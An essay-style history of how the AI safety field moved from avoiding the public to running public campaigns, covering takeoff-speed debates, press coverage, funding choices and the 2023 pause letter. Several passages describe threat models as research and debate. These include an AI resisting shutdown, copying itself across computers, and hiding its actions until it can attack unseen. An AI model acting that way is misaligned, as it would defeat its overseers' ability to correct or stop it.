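# Public opinion in AI safety strategy, from avoiding the public to mass campaigns

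## Why the speed of AI progress decides whether the public can matter

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI kills humanity or permanently ends human control of the future. The worry is that machines may one day exceed people at nearly every intellectual task, and that their makers may fail to give them goals that fit human interests. A machine with the wrong goals would have a reason to resist its operators, because a shutdown would keep it from reaching those goals. Some computer scientists reject this reasoning. Yann LeCun argues that superintelligent machines would have no inherent desire to preserve themselves.

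The AI safety field is a loose community of researchers, donors and policy advocates who try to reduce the risks from AI. For most of its history it addressed scientists and officials and avoided the general public. From 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, parts of the field turned to polls, open letters, protests, paid media and elections. Whether that can work depends a good deal on timing. Laws take months or years to pass, and voters seldom demand them over a danger they know only from argument. Public pressure can therefore help most if AI becomes visibly powerful some years before it becomes uncontrollable.

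### Bostrom's three speeds

Takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom separated how long this transition takes from when it begins. Someone can believe that human-level AI is a century away and that takeoff will then take only days. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, summarises Bostrom's three cases: a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

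The slow case leaves ample time for politics. Governments can try one approach after another, new experts can be trained, and states can negotiate treaties and work out how to enforce them. Bostrom also included grassroots campaigns by people the change disadvantages. In the fast case, the outcome may be beyond repair before anyone notices anything unusual, so everything depends on preparations made beforehand.

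In Bostrom's moderate case, people have some chance to respond but no time to build new institutions, so they must use the ones they already have. Developments might stay secret inside a state programme or a company, or they might be highly visible. In the visible case, Bostrom imagined digital workers flooding the labour market over a few years, and mass protests by people who had lost their jobs. He thought such upheaval could ruin a careful response, but might also open the way to solutions too radical for calmer times.

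He considered the slow case improbable. His argument uses a simple ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled design effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it. Bostrom expected optimisation power to grow once AI neared human level, because success would attract money and talent, and to grow faster still after the "crossover", the point past which the system does most of the work of improving itself. If the design effort it supplies then rises in proportion to its intelligence while recalcitrance holds steady, the ratio of optimisation power to recalcitrance yields exponential growth in intelligence, and faster growth if recalcitrance falls.

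*Superintelligence 6* lays out this argument in ten steps but does not find it convincing. The most disputed step is the claim that heavy effort before the crossover either causes explosive growth directly or means that the crossover is near. The guide uses an example to show how weak such feedback can be. If Google made its search engine 10 per cent faster, and its staff spent half a per cent of their working hours on searches, the company would save 0.05 per cent of its work time. A project has to supply a very large share of its own inputs before such improvements compound dramatically.

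### How concern might spread through society

Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they would last. In 2014 the Oxford researchers Cotton-Barratt and Ord asked what people would do with that time, and whether a slow takeoff was therefore preferable. They used a shorter scale than Bostrom's, in which a slow takeoff took years or decades and a fast one took months, weeks or days.

They gave three reasons to expect a better outcome from a slow takeoff. Safety researchers would know what kind of system they were dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable. Power would probably stay spread among several developers, though the two were unsure whether that was good overall. The third reason, which they called perhaps more crucial, was that worry about AI would spread far beyond specialists. Because the problem would look imminent, public support for dealing with it could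 match or exceed support for work on climate change. Total safety work might grow by a factor of hundreds.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord drew two pieces of advice from this. People with any influence over the speed of takeoff should push for a slow one, but safety researchers should mostly prepare for a fast one, because hardly anyone else would then be working on the problem and each extra contribution would matter more. They thought the field had absorbed the advice about research but were less sure it had given enough weight to the advice about pushing for a slow takeoff. A small community that follows only the research advice will plan as though the public will never get involved.

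The mechanism was a conjecture. The essay offered the climate comparison as something easy to imagine and gave no evidence that people mobilise once a danger is close.

A public that notices trouble can also help to stop it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) calls it "correction" when people see an AI system seeking power and prevent it. Some corrections are easy, as when a laboratory finds that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. Others may be close to impossible, for example if a system has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world. The essay concludes that such efforts might well avert catastrophe but are not guaranteed to.

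### Does weaker AI transform the world first?

Takeoffs are hard to classify by duration alone because, as AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, notes, the criteria for saying that one has happened are generally ambiguous. Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) proposes a test that uses economic statistics. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval starts; otherwise almost any growing economy would pass.

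Christiano's "slow" takeoff includes several years of economic growth at nearly seven times the present rate. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blogger's account of the debate, which means it grows roughly 2.8 per cent a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 per cent. On Bostrom's scale, Christiano's slow takeoff counts as moderate. "Gradual takeoff" is a better name for it because weaker systems change the world visibly for years before the most powerful ones exist.

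Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the best version, so somebody will build it first. He also argued that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would still transform the economy and military power almost as much. He therefore expected the most dangerous systems to appear in a world that AI had already radically changed, where officials had had time to understand what was happening and engineers had had time to experiment. He did not find this especially comforting, because the whole process might last only a few years and people could easily fail if they had not prepared.

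He considered human evolution the best argument against his view. Chimpanzee brains are much like human ones, yet chimpanzees have far less than a tenth of human power over the world. He replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or engineering, whereas companies will build AI to be useful at every stage, so its usefulness should rise more smoothly.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk who expects a sudden takeoff, responded to the essay line by line in 2021. He agreed that every powerful system has precursors but denied that the precursors must have much effect. He argued that a design with 95 per cent of the right ideas may have almost none of the effect, and that some thresholds are sharp. For example, an AI that can hide most of its actions has reason to wait until it can hide all of them before it attacks. He also doubted that weaker AI would overcome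 the world's existing obstacles fast enough to double the economy. He pointed out that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and that the remaining delay was bureaucratic. He expected world output to stay near its usual trend until an abrupt end.

Christiano had written that everyone would probably be "freaking out" by the time very powerful AI arrived. Yudkowsky replied, in part, that people had reacted to Covid too, but regulators kept to their usual pace and politicians never discussed measures that seemed obvious to him. On this view, public fear does not necessarily lead to the response specialists hoped for.

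Christiano's case for an alert public depends on two premises. The first is that most inventions are preceded by cruder versions. This is true, and he cited a long technological record for it, with nuclear weapons as the largest exception. The second premise, that the cruder version will have nearly as much effect, is far less certain.

Economic output is also an imperfect guide to what people outside the AI laboratories can see. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats the growth of AI abilities and their spread through the economy as separate processes. If abilities grow fast and spread slowly, outsiders may learn little until a company decides to release a product. People who expect a gradual takeoff generally think the two processes will stay close together, while those who expect a rapid one think they could diverge widely. *Is Power-Seeking AI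 an Existential Risk?* points out that a takeoff can be fast and still follow earlier trends, with no developer far ahead of the others. Voters would then have seen it coming, in a sense, but would still have had little time to act.

### Why slower is not simply safer

Even people who think a gradual takeoff is safer overall see ways it could go badly. One is that people get used to AI. Each year that AI improves without disaster makes the next warning sound more alarmist. That reaction is partly reasonable, because a good record is evidence that AI has been safe so far. Meanwhile, companies and governments come to depend on the technology. Societies have occasionally given up a technology, but mostly when the harm was visible and continuing or when the sacrifice was small.

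Gradual progress can also weaken scrutiny inside the laboratories. People think carefully about danger before a single obvious threshold, such as the first test of an atomic bomb. Physicists on the bomb project checked beforehand whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. When progress comes as a long series of small improvements, researchers may take each step without reassessing the danger. Users may also stop checking the systems' answers, much as people stop checking a calculator's.

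Mass unemployment along the way could bring unrest and sweep aside institutions that reformers had spent years preparing. The opposite is possible as well. AI could come to resemble nuclear power, where everybody takes heavy safety requirements for granted, perhaps after an accident on the scale of Chernobyl. (Whether a warning shot, an alarming incident short of catastrophe, would have that effect is a dispute of its own.)

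Five years of gradual takeoff might leave much less usable time for politics than five ordinary years. Technology may accelerate while people go on thinking, learning and negotiating at their old pace, and many political institutions keep to rigid schedules. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) illustrates this with an imaginary version of the century from 1925 to 2025, in which all the same inventions arrive but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. People with so little time to think would plainly make worse decisions.

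### Opinion, salience and constituency

Even if the public does have time, it still matters what kind of concern people develop. Commentators often confuse three words that are worth distinguishing.

An opinion is the answer someone gives when asked. A resident who tells a surveyor that the town should repair the library roof has an opinion. Salience is how much an issue matters to people when nobody prompts them. The roof is salient to the resident if she brings it up herself when a neighbour asks what is wrong with the town. A constituency is a group of voters who care enough about an issue to reward or punish politicians over it. The roof has a constituency if residents vote out the councillor who cut the repair budget.

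Voters can think AI is dangerous without making it a political priority. The American magazine The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27 per cent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, while 6 per cent put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of the sample thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two. A voter may care a great deal about a third issue, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, compared it with abortion. American polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but they gave little sign of how badly Republicans would suffer once it happened.

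Talking about AI more does not reliably close the gap. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Participants saw competing political accounts of how AI and automation affect the economy. The accounts moved policy preferences in the expected directions but made people less willing to take political action. The result may not carry over to messages about extinction, but it gives reason to doubt that persuading people will turn them into activists.

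Public attention to AI may also focus on the wrong issues. In *Seductive Salience*, a 2026 essay on AI politics, Leicht predicts that once AI is a major public issue, people will blame it for all kinds of cultural grievances and for unemployment, whatever the cause. Policy would then swing with the national mood and lose the precision that safety rules need. He concedes that some measures, such as large-scale redistribution, can never pass without public attention. His forecast rests on a few recent episodes, but voters could mobilize around AI while caring little about existential risk.

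### Inside game and outside game

The inside game is influencing decision-makers through private access, and the outside game is influencing them through public pressure. A parent who wants a pedestrian crossing outside a school plays the inside game when she rings a councillor she knows, and the outside game when she gathers fifty other parents with placards in front of the town hall.

The AI safety movement has historically relied mostly on the inside game, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. Much of this work leaves no public trace. In *The invisible side of AI governance*, a member of the French group CeSIA says 70 per cent of the group's work is of this kind, mainly memos and letters for individual policymakers. The post classes newspaper articles, public statements and work with online creators as the outside game.

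Takeoff speed affects the inside game and the outside game differently. An official who already trusts an adviser can act within days, provided the necessary powers exist. A public campaign has to inform people, make them care about the issue and then persuade politicians that votes depend on it, which usually takes years. In a fast takeoff, the outside game can contribute only what it achieved beforehand, such as a law already in force or an agency already staffed. A gradual takeoff gives campaigners time to respond to events, but it also gives companies that oppose them time to organise.

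## Why early AI safety advocates avoided the public, to 2021

Before 2022, people who feared existential risk from AI published their work openly, and a few reached large audiences, but they seldom campaigned. They had at least considered the idea, since *AI Risk and Opportunity*, an early online series on strategy, listed raising awareness of safety concerns as one of several options. Their experience with the press in 2014 and 2015 helped discourage them from campaigning.

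### The Terminator problem

In 2014, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* became a bestseller, and the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk were telling reporters that AI might end humanity. Newspapers often illustrated such warnings with armed robots. Emilia Javorsky works at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm. She told Hilden, in *How new science fiction could help us improve AI*, that every early article about the institute's work on AI risk featured the Terminator, the killer robot of the Hollywood films. In 2014 Muehlhauser directed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations. That year he wrote *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* for the World Economic Forum's website to correct misunderstandings, and even that article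 appeared with a photograph of a humanoid robot's hand.

The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* argues that the typical robot story combines three mistakes, about consciousness, evil and robots. Consciousness is irrelevant because a driverless car that hits a pedestrian does the same damage whether or not it has experiences. A very intelligent machine could also harm people without malice if it competently pursued the wrong goals, just as people building a hydroelectric dam may flood an anthill without hating ants. Nor would it need a body, since with an internet connection it could make money on financial markets and pay people to act for it or trick them into doing so.

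This is a better account of the danger, but it takes several paragraphs to explain, whereas readers can take in a picture of a metal skeleton with red eyes at a glance. After 2022 some advocates defended the Terminator comparison as close enough. The pictures also annoyed people whose help the field wanted. The guide's author sympathised with Rodney Brooks and other robotics pioneers, who felt that tabloids had demonised them.

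### An open letter to researchers

In January 2015 the institute tried to set a different tone by bringing about 70 researchers to a hotel in San Juan, Puerto Rico, for three days of talks on AI safety. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) recounts that the organisers, who wanted researchers to speak candidly, invited no reporters, gave the press no notice and afterwards declined to release a full guest list.

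On 11 January the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had already signed it, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), an announcement by CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. The letter is mild. It recommends more research on making AI robust and beneficial, and suggests that AI might help to eradicate disease and poverty. It refers to danger only in the phrase "potential pitfalls" and in a sentence saying that AI systems must do what people want. It does not mention extinction or regulation.

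The letter was mild enough for people with opposing views to sign. Yudkowsky signed, and so did Yann LeCun, who rejects the case for existential risk. Other signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected researchers in machine learning, and all three founders of the AI company DeepMind. More than 8,000 people eventually signed. The letter made safety a respectable topic for researchers in 2015 without requiring them to take a position on existential risk.

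Press coverage did not reflect the change of tone. Popular Science complained that CNET and BBC News had presented the letter as a call to protect humanity from machines or to rein in research, and that neither had quoted anyone who helped write it. Viktoriya Krakovna, a founder of the institute, was alarmed that the coverage focused almost entirely on superintelligence. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who contributed to the letter, said one of its purposes had been to calm such fears. He was more worried about software that was faulty or went too far, such as a mortgage company's system that breaks privacy law.

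Soon after the magazine article appeared, Musk announced a $10 million gift for the institute's research grants and spoke of outcomes from which civilisation might not recover. The writer then added a note admitting that he had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence, which a document published with the letter had covered in its own section. The reporters had misread the letter, but they were partly right about what some of its organisers feared.

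### The case for restraint

This kind of coverage made the field's largest funder wary of publicity. In 2016 Karnofsky explained in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* why the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker he led, would make AI risk a priority, but he warned that it would be easy to do harm while trying to do good. Efforts to publicise the risk could lead to crude and inaccurate reporting, and he thought they already had to some degree. Such reporting could bring premature regulation, and many AI researchers who opposed regulation might then become hostile to any discussion of risk.

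This argument assumes that the people who build AI systems must also solve the technical safety problems, which would make their goodwill matter more than the public's, and that they had not yet made up their minds. Karnofsky had some evidence for the second assumption. His team asked 35 AI researchers for conversations and held 25. Although it made a particular effort to find sceptics, it met fewer strong ones than it expected, and most of the researchers had spent little time on the question. A few prominent people who seemed likely to be highly sceptical declined to talk, so the sample was probably friendlier than the profession as a whole. The prediction that publicity would turn researchers hostile was still a guess, but the way Brooks and Selman had reacted to the headlines made it plausible.

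Karnofsky also thought that regulation would have been a mistake at the time. He believed that the AI systems of 2016 did a lot of good and posed few risks, and that rules might slow them down or drive research underground or abroad. He worried that paying people to study the misuse of AI would give them an incentive to attract attention to it. He was even open to funding institutions that would only argue against government intervention for the foreseeable future. He therefore had little reason to fund public pressure, because there was no law he wanted the public to demand.

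A more general argument came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and supplied much of AI safety's early money and staff. *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (Vaughan, 2017) explained why the Centre for Effective Altruism had grown sceptical of mass media. Vaughan compared publicity to the children's game in which a whispered message gets distorted as it passes down a line. Fidelity is how much of an idea survives being passed on. He judged a channel by four things: how many ideas it can carry, how much nuance it allows, whether the setting encourages people to change their minds, and whether the speaker can adjust to the listener's response. A heated political argument on Twitter fails on all four, while a long private conversation does well.

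His main example was "earning to give", the idea that some people can do the most good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of their salary. Its supporters had written a 15-page philosophy paper and a 100-page thesis about it, but newspapers told readers to join Wall Street and save the world.

Vaughan argued that the harm from such distortion could outweigh the benefit of reaching more people. He drew on a model in Cotton-Barratt's *How valuable is movement growth?*, which tracks how much people know about a movement and how favourably they feel towards it. If a simplified message makes people aware of an idea without making them like it, the movement may gain some followers now but lose a larger number who would have joined after a better introduction. The argument assumes that many people would accept the full version if they heard it, and that a bad first impression is hard to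 undo.

Vaughan was writing about effective altruism as a whole. His argument has a weakness when applied to AI, because it assumes the audience has heard nothing yet, and by 2017 many people had seen the Terminator films and the headlines. Specialists who stayed silent could not keep a crude version of the idea from the public, and they left that version unanswered. Vaughan did not recommend silence, and his organisation moved towards books, podcasts and conferences, but these mostly reach people who seek them out.

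Advocates also feared that AI would become a partisan issue. If politicians take opposing sides once an issue becomes prominent, a safety law that needs votes from both parties might pass quietly but stall if it drew attention. American commentators call this kind of out-of-sight agreement "Secret Congress", and *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, applies the term to the field's habits. Quiet work did not earn trust from both sides, however. The article cites a former Biden administration official, quoted in Politico, who said that Silicon Valley placed effective altruists barely to the right of Elizabeth Warren, a left-wing Democratic senator, while the left in Washington regarded them as the devil.

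Publicity might also speed up the technology. To explain why superhuman AI is dangerous, an advocate has to explain how powerful it would be, and some listeners will conclude that they should build it before anyone else does. Transformer describes this as a reason for working quietly and adds that the fear was not paranoid, since Bostrom's book partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. That example is an odd argument against public campaigns, because OpenAI's founders were wealthy technologists and researchers, the kind of people the inside game cultivates. If warnings can start a race, warning investors privately is at least as risky as publishing newspaper articles.

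Finally, some advocates doubted that a mass movement could succeed in time. Yudkowsky (2008) described what he called majoritarian strategies, which work only if a movement grows until it can defeat its opponents in public policy. He warned that they take enormous effort and a good deal of luck, and that history books record the few movements that won but leave out the many that came to nothing. He said nobody should attempt one without being willing to devote their life to it, and that even this would not be enough. He thought local strategies, which a small, well-funded group can carry out on its own, were usually more plausible. Advocates who also expected a fast takeoff had a stronger reason to agree, because a campaign would have to succeed before takeoff began. But this argument rules out a campaign only if people will not act on a danger they cannot yet see.

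### Waiting for permission to worry

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017), an essay announced in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), offers a reason to expect this. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly whatever the human mind can. The essay begins with a 1968 psychology experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Five of eight groups of three students did not react to the smoke or report it, even when it made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

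The effect is larger than it first appears. If each student in a group of three had behaved like a student alone, at least one would have responded in about 98 per cent of groups, since the chance that all three do nothing is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 1.6 per cent. Only three groups in eight responded. The usual explanation is that each person tries to look calm while checking whether the others are worried, so everyone sees the others looking calm.

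Yudkowsky used this to explain what a fire alarm does. Most alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. People still walk out when it rings, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it and nobody will look foolish for leaving. He thought people who hesitate believe they are waiting for better evidence, when they are really waiting until it is socially safe to react.

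He then argued that AGI would have no alarm of this kind, because people could dispute every sign that it was near. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but they also learned that chess was easier for machines than it had looked. Even insiders misjudge how close a technology is. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. He suspected that most AI experts had no real forecast. At one conference, a panel of prominent researchers agreed that AGI was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive feat they were sure AI could not perform within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers.

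He was criticizing researchers and donors who planned to start work on safety later, when the danger was clearer, not arguing against public campaigns. But he was scornful about how the public would react. He thought any general panic would come by coincidence, probably set off by a Hollywood film, and would focus on trivial dangers. He also doubted that institutions would learn much from a shock, since those that have ignored plain warnings usually keep making mistakes after the next one.

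Oren Etzioni, who then led the Allen Institute for AI, suggested by contrast that certain achievements could warn people well before AGI arrived, like canaries in a coal mine. A reply on a forum for effective altruists, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, objected that such warnings help only if they leave ample time before AGI. This dispute also depended partly on the speed of takeoff.

Yudkowsky's essay shows that experts may never agree on when AGI will arrive, but not that people will never feel free to worry about it. The experiment he cites suggests that they can. Students who were alone in a room with smoke acted without an alarm, while the others held back because of how the people beside them behaved. That behaviour can change without any new evidence of danger. Yudkowsky conceded as much when he credited Musk's tweets about Bostrom's book with widening the range of opinions that people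 could respectably hold, and said that the computer scientist Stuart Russell's open support had helped. Prominent people who say publicly that they are afraid can therefore help others feel free to worry, which is part of what an alarm does.

### Which reasons needed a fast takeoff

The claim that the public could do nothing useful depended almost entirely on the assumption of a fast takeoff. The fire-alarm argument depended less on speed, because experts could disagree about AGI during a gradual takeoff too. But voters could object to losing their jobs to machines without forecasting AGI, so public pressure could grow while experts still disagreed about when AGI would arrive.

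The concern about credibility with researchers depended on opinion within the profession, not on takeoff speed, and it would lose most of its force if leading researchers began to give the warnings themselves. Karnofsky objected to regulation because the AI systems of 2016 were weak, so stronger systems would undermine his objection whether takeoff was fast or slow.

A gradual takeoff weakens the argument about hype, because companies with products to sell will advertise the power of AI whatever its critics do. It also changes the argument about fidelity, because people who use AI every day have better information than a film can give them. Using a chatbot still teaches them little about what happens when a far more capable system has the wrong goals. A gradual takeoff strengthens the concern about partisanship, since parties have years to take sides.

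Karnofsky expected that many people would be intensely aware of the benefits and risks of transformative AI, by which he meant AI as consequential as the industrial revolution, when it was very close. Yudkowsky did not. Either view could justify leaving the public alone, because public awareness would either develop without help or not develop in a useful way.

### Where the money went

Donors paid for research and for the people who could do it. Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for grants to researchers. The first round awarded about $7 million to 37 projects. Open Philanthropy helped fund that round and insisted that a panel of experts choose the winners. Karnofsky wrote that it would not have taken part if non-technical staff had chosen them.

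By October 2016 Open Philanthropy had given about $7.5 million to work on AI risk, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Nearly three-quarters of that was a single $5.5 million grant for a new centre under Stuart Russell at the University of California, Berkeley. Karnofsky planned future grants for technical research, independent policy analysis, fellowships for people who might enter the field, and existing organisations that worked on AI risk. He did not list advertising, polling or grassroots organising.

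This was a reasonable way to build a profession that barely existed. Karnofsky wanted above all to increase the number of technically trained people who thought about the risk, and he expected philanthropy to take a long time to produce results. The same spending did little to prepare the field for a political contest, because training researchers does not produce a mailing list or a group of voters in a senator's home state.

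### The charge of exclusion

Critics later called this restraint a fault of character as well as strategy. A 2026 article in Transformer argues that AI safety work "excluded the public by design", on the theory that a small group of very clever people could save the world without anyone's help or permission. It says that industry lobbyists, populist politicians and radicalised individuals filled the resulting vacuum. Will Petillo, a volunteer with the campaign group PauseAI, told the podcast Into AI Safety in 2025 that people in the field had thought the subject was too complicated for the public, or that people who believed they understood it would pull the cause off course and make things worse. He and his colleagues believed that ordinary people could grasp the core ideas and should have a say, since AI affects everyone.

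Some specialists shared part of the criticism. Transformer cites a survey from about 2024 in which 17 prominent AI safety experts named the field's mistakes. Their main complaints were that the field was too insular and its arguments too theoretical. Richard Ngo, a researcher who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, thought the field relied too much on fundraising and back-room deals. He pointed out that outsiders cannot easily distinguish this from a deliberate pursuit of power, whatever motives people profess.

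The phrase "by design" fits only some of these decisions. The organisers in San Juan deliberately shut out reporters, and the Centre for Effective Altruism deliberately turned away from mass media. But the institute put its letter online for thousands of people to sign, and Karnofsky published his reasons for caution where anyone could read them and object. The public could follow much of the discussion but had no role in it, since the letter was a call for research and Karnofsky's grants went to specialists.

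It is hard to judge whether an earlier campaign would have done better. In 2016 its organisers would have had to warn people about systems that did not exist, and they had no agreed law to propose. The claim that silence created a vacuum is stronger for the last years of the period, when AI was improving quickly and the field had more money and staff. Petillo himself had read about AI risk online ten or fifteen years before his interview, but he treated it as an interesting problem for later until ChatGPT came out.

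## The turn to the public, 2022 and 2023

In early 2022, people in AI safety were still arguing about whether to let journalists compare the danger from AI to a film. By September 2023, a few of them were protesting outside Meta's offices in San Francisco, and many more had signed public letters about the risk.

### In defence of the Terminator

In March 2021, on the podcast The Weeds, host Matthew Yglesias asked Kelsey Piper, a journalist who covers AI risk, whether the threat in the Terminator films was real. Piper answered that AI risk did not look much like the films, and that stories about robots that hate humanity had damaged the cause. Most prominent advocates gave the same answer. The blogger skluug attacked that answer in *AI Risk is Like Terminator; Stop Saying It's Not* (2022).

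The essay reduces the case for existential risk to two claims that also underlie the films: people may build machines more powerful than themselves, and those machines may not share human goals. Advocates usually objected that film robots act out of hatred, so skluug checked the scripts. In the first film, Skynet, a military computer network, decides that all people are a threat. In the second, its operators panic and try to switch it off, and it fights back. Safety researchers expect a machine with the wrong goals to resist shutdown for much the same reason.

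skluug thought the usual denial was misleading, because advocates chose it to avoid sounding silly and not because the comparison was false. The denial could also backfire. An advocate who says the danger is nothing like the Terminator, and then describes machines wiping out humanity, leaves listeners wondering whether they have misunderstood. It also wasted a story that nearly everyone knew. The philosopher Toby Ord had described how the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* helped to win political support for tracking asteroids, although he doubted that other risks could repeat that success.

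Readers objected that the films encourage false hopes by showing a roughly fair fight against humanoid robots, whereas many researchers expect people to lose at once to a machine that needs no body. skluug had already argued that this made the real danger worse than the Terminator. Others pointed out that engineers and officials decide quickly whether an idea deserves their time, and that a film comparison might put them off even if it persuaded other people. skluug accepted much of this and conceded that calling the denial "fundamentally dishonest" had been too idealistic.

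A stronger objection to the essay's main claim came from a survey of prominent AI safety and governance researchers. skluug had assumed that the fears of Yudkowsky and Christiano represented the field, and one of the people who ran the survey replied that they did not. Respondents had supposed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated how likely each of five scenarios was. The median answers for the two most Terminator-like scenarios were 10 and 12 per cent. The other medians were 12.5 per cent for a slow disaster caused by AI systems that do their jobs too well, 10 per cent for deliberate misuse, and 10 per cent for a war between people that AI makes worse. (Medians need not add up to 100.) The film therefore resembles some of what specialists feared, and skluug admitted to having had only a narrow part of the field in mind.

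Yglesias took skluug's side in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies* (2022). AI researchers who dismissed the danger complained about the films, which he took as a sign that worried researchers should use them. The complaints are weak evidence, because the films could frighten people without teaching them anything useful. He also used the films to make a political argument. In the second, the heroes destroy the company building Skynet, but in the third this turns out only to have delayed it, because rival armies still want such systems. Yglesias concluded that a national ban would hand the lead to China and that the only way out was to build safe machines. He admitted he was not sure public awareness mattered much. Even people who wanted to speak plainly to the public in 2022 did not necessarily want the public to demand anything.

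### Slowing down becomes a serious option

The missing demand came from a debate inside the field. Three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, asked why people who feared extinction had hardly considered trying to delay the technology. They had spent more than a decade on the extremely ambitious project of designing a perfectly safe superintelligence, yet they dismissed delay as unrealistic. Grace had no strong view on whether any particular attempt to slow AI was wise, but she thought the first guess should be "probably" and that the field should at least think about it before ruling it out.

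She collected the objections. Some people argued that a slowdown in America would help less careful countries, and that criticism would discourage the most careful companies and leave the reckless ones in front. Others thought that delay would gain only a few years, that nobody could persuade AI professors, let alone the public, or that ignorant regulators would write useless rules. Some thought fast progress was safer because it would be smoother. Another objection was social, since many safety advocates had friends at the AI companies and valued those friendships partly because they might make the companies more careful.

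Grace first answered the belief that technology cannot be stopped. She argued that people often slow down valuable technologies out of caution, though she did not think all this caution was wise. Her examples included nuclear energy, human cloning and geoengineering. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year. She also argued that commercial pressure is weaker than people imagine. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn the mould into a drug until 1939.

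She also doubted that a slowdown would need a world government. People coordinate all the time without treaties. Hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes, even people who find them more beautiful, because it would look odd. If enough people came to see a kind of AI research as dangerous, their disapproval would affect which jobs scientists took, what rules laboratories adopted and which laws passed. Her list of things to do therefore included television appearances, opinion articles and help for people who were already worried, as well as less public measures such as limits on the supply of computing power.

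These examples show that restraint is possible, but few of them involve a technology that companies and armies want as much as they want AI. Grace answered that a machine that would probably destroy its makers is worthless to them, so no one has an economic incentive to build it. As she acknowledged, this helps only if the harm does not come long after the rewards and if the makers believe in the danger, so her argument depends on persuasion.

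ChatGPT made it easier to persuade the public about AI risk. By early 2023 anyone with an internet connection could talk to an advanced AI system. This made the subject harder to dismiss as science fiction, although ChatGPT did not show that AI could kill anyone.

### The pause letter

Eight years after the mild open letter on research priorities, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that same month, for at least six months. In this debate, a pause is a halt to developing the most capable AI systems. The institute wanted this pause to be public and verifiable and to cover every important developer, and it asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly.

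Developers and outside experts were to spend the six months writing shared safety rules, which independent auditors would enforce. The letter also proposes measures for governments, including new regulators, a system for tracking large concentrations of computing power, and liability for harm that AI causes. It is far more political than its predecessor. It asks whether people should automate away fulfilling jobs or risk losing control of civilisation, and argues that such choices should not belong to "unelected tech leaders". It also cites OpenAI's own statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and says that point has come.

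On 29 March, Fortune (2023) reported that the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause had more than 1,100 signatures. The signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and two heads of AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. The institute put Yoshua Bengio first in its list of prominent signatories, and Stuart Russell also signed. The total eventually reached 31,810. On 31 March the institute clarified in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want to ban all AI research or withdraw products already on the market.

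No major laboratory paused, and in July Musk announced his own AI company, xAI. That September, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism introduced a debate on the subject in *Debate series* (2023). He thought the letter was unlikely to halt development, but credited it with drawing substantial attention to slowing AI as a way to reduce existential risk. Pollsters also began asking Americans about a pause, and majorities said they supported one.

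Some people thought the letter was too weak. Yudkowsky, who in 2008 had doubted that mass political strategies were worth attempting, wrote an article for Time in the same week. He called for an indefinite worldwide ban that states would back with force if necessary, including air strikes on illegal data centres. His organisation, MIRI, later made communication with the public and policymakers its priority.

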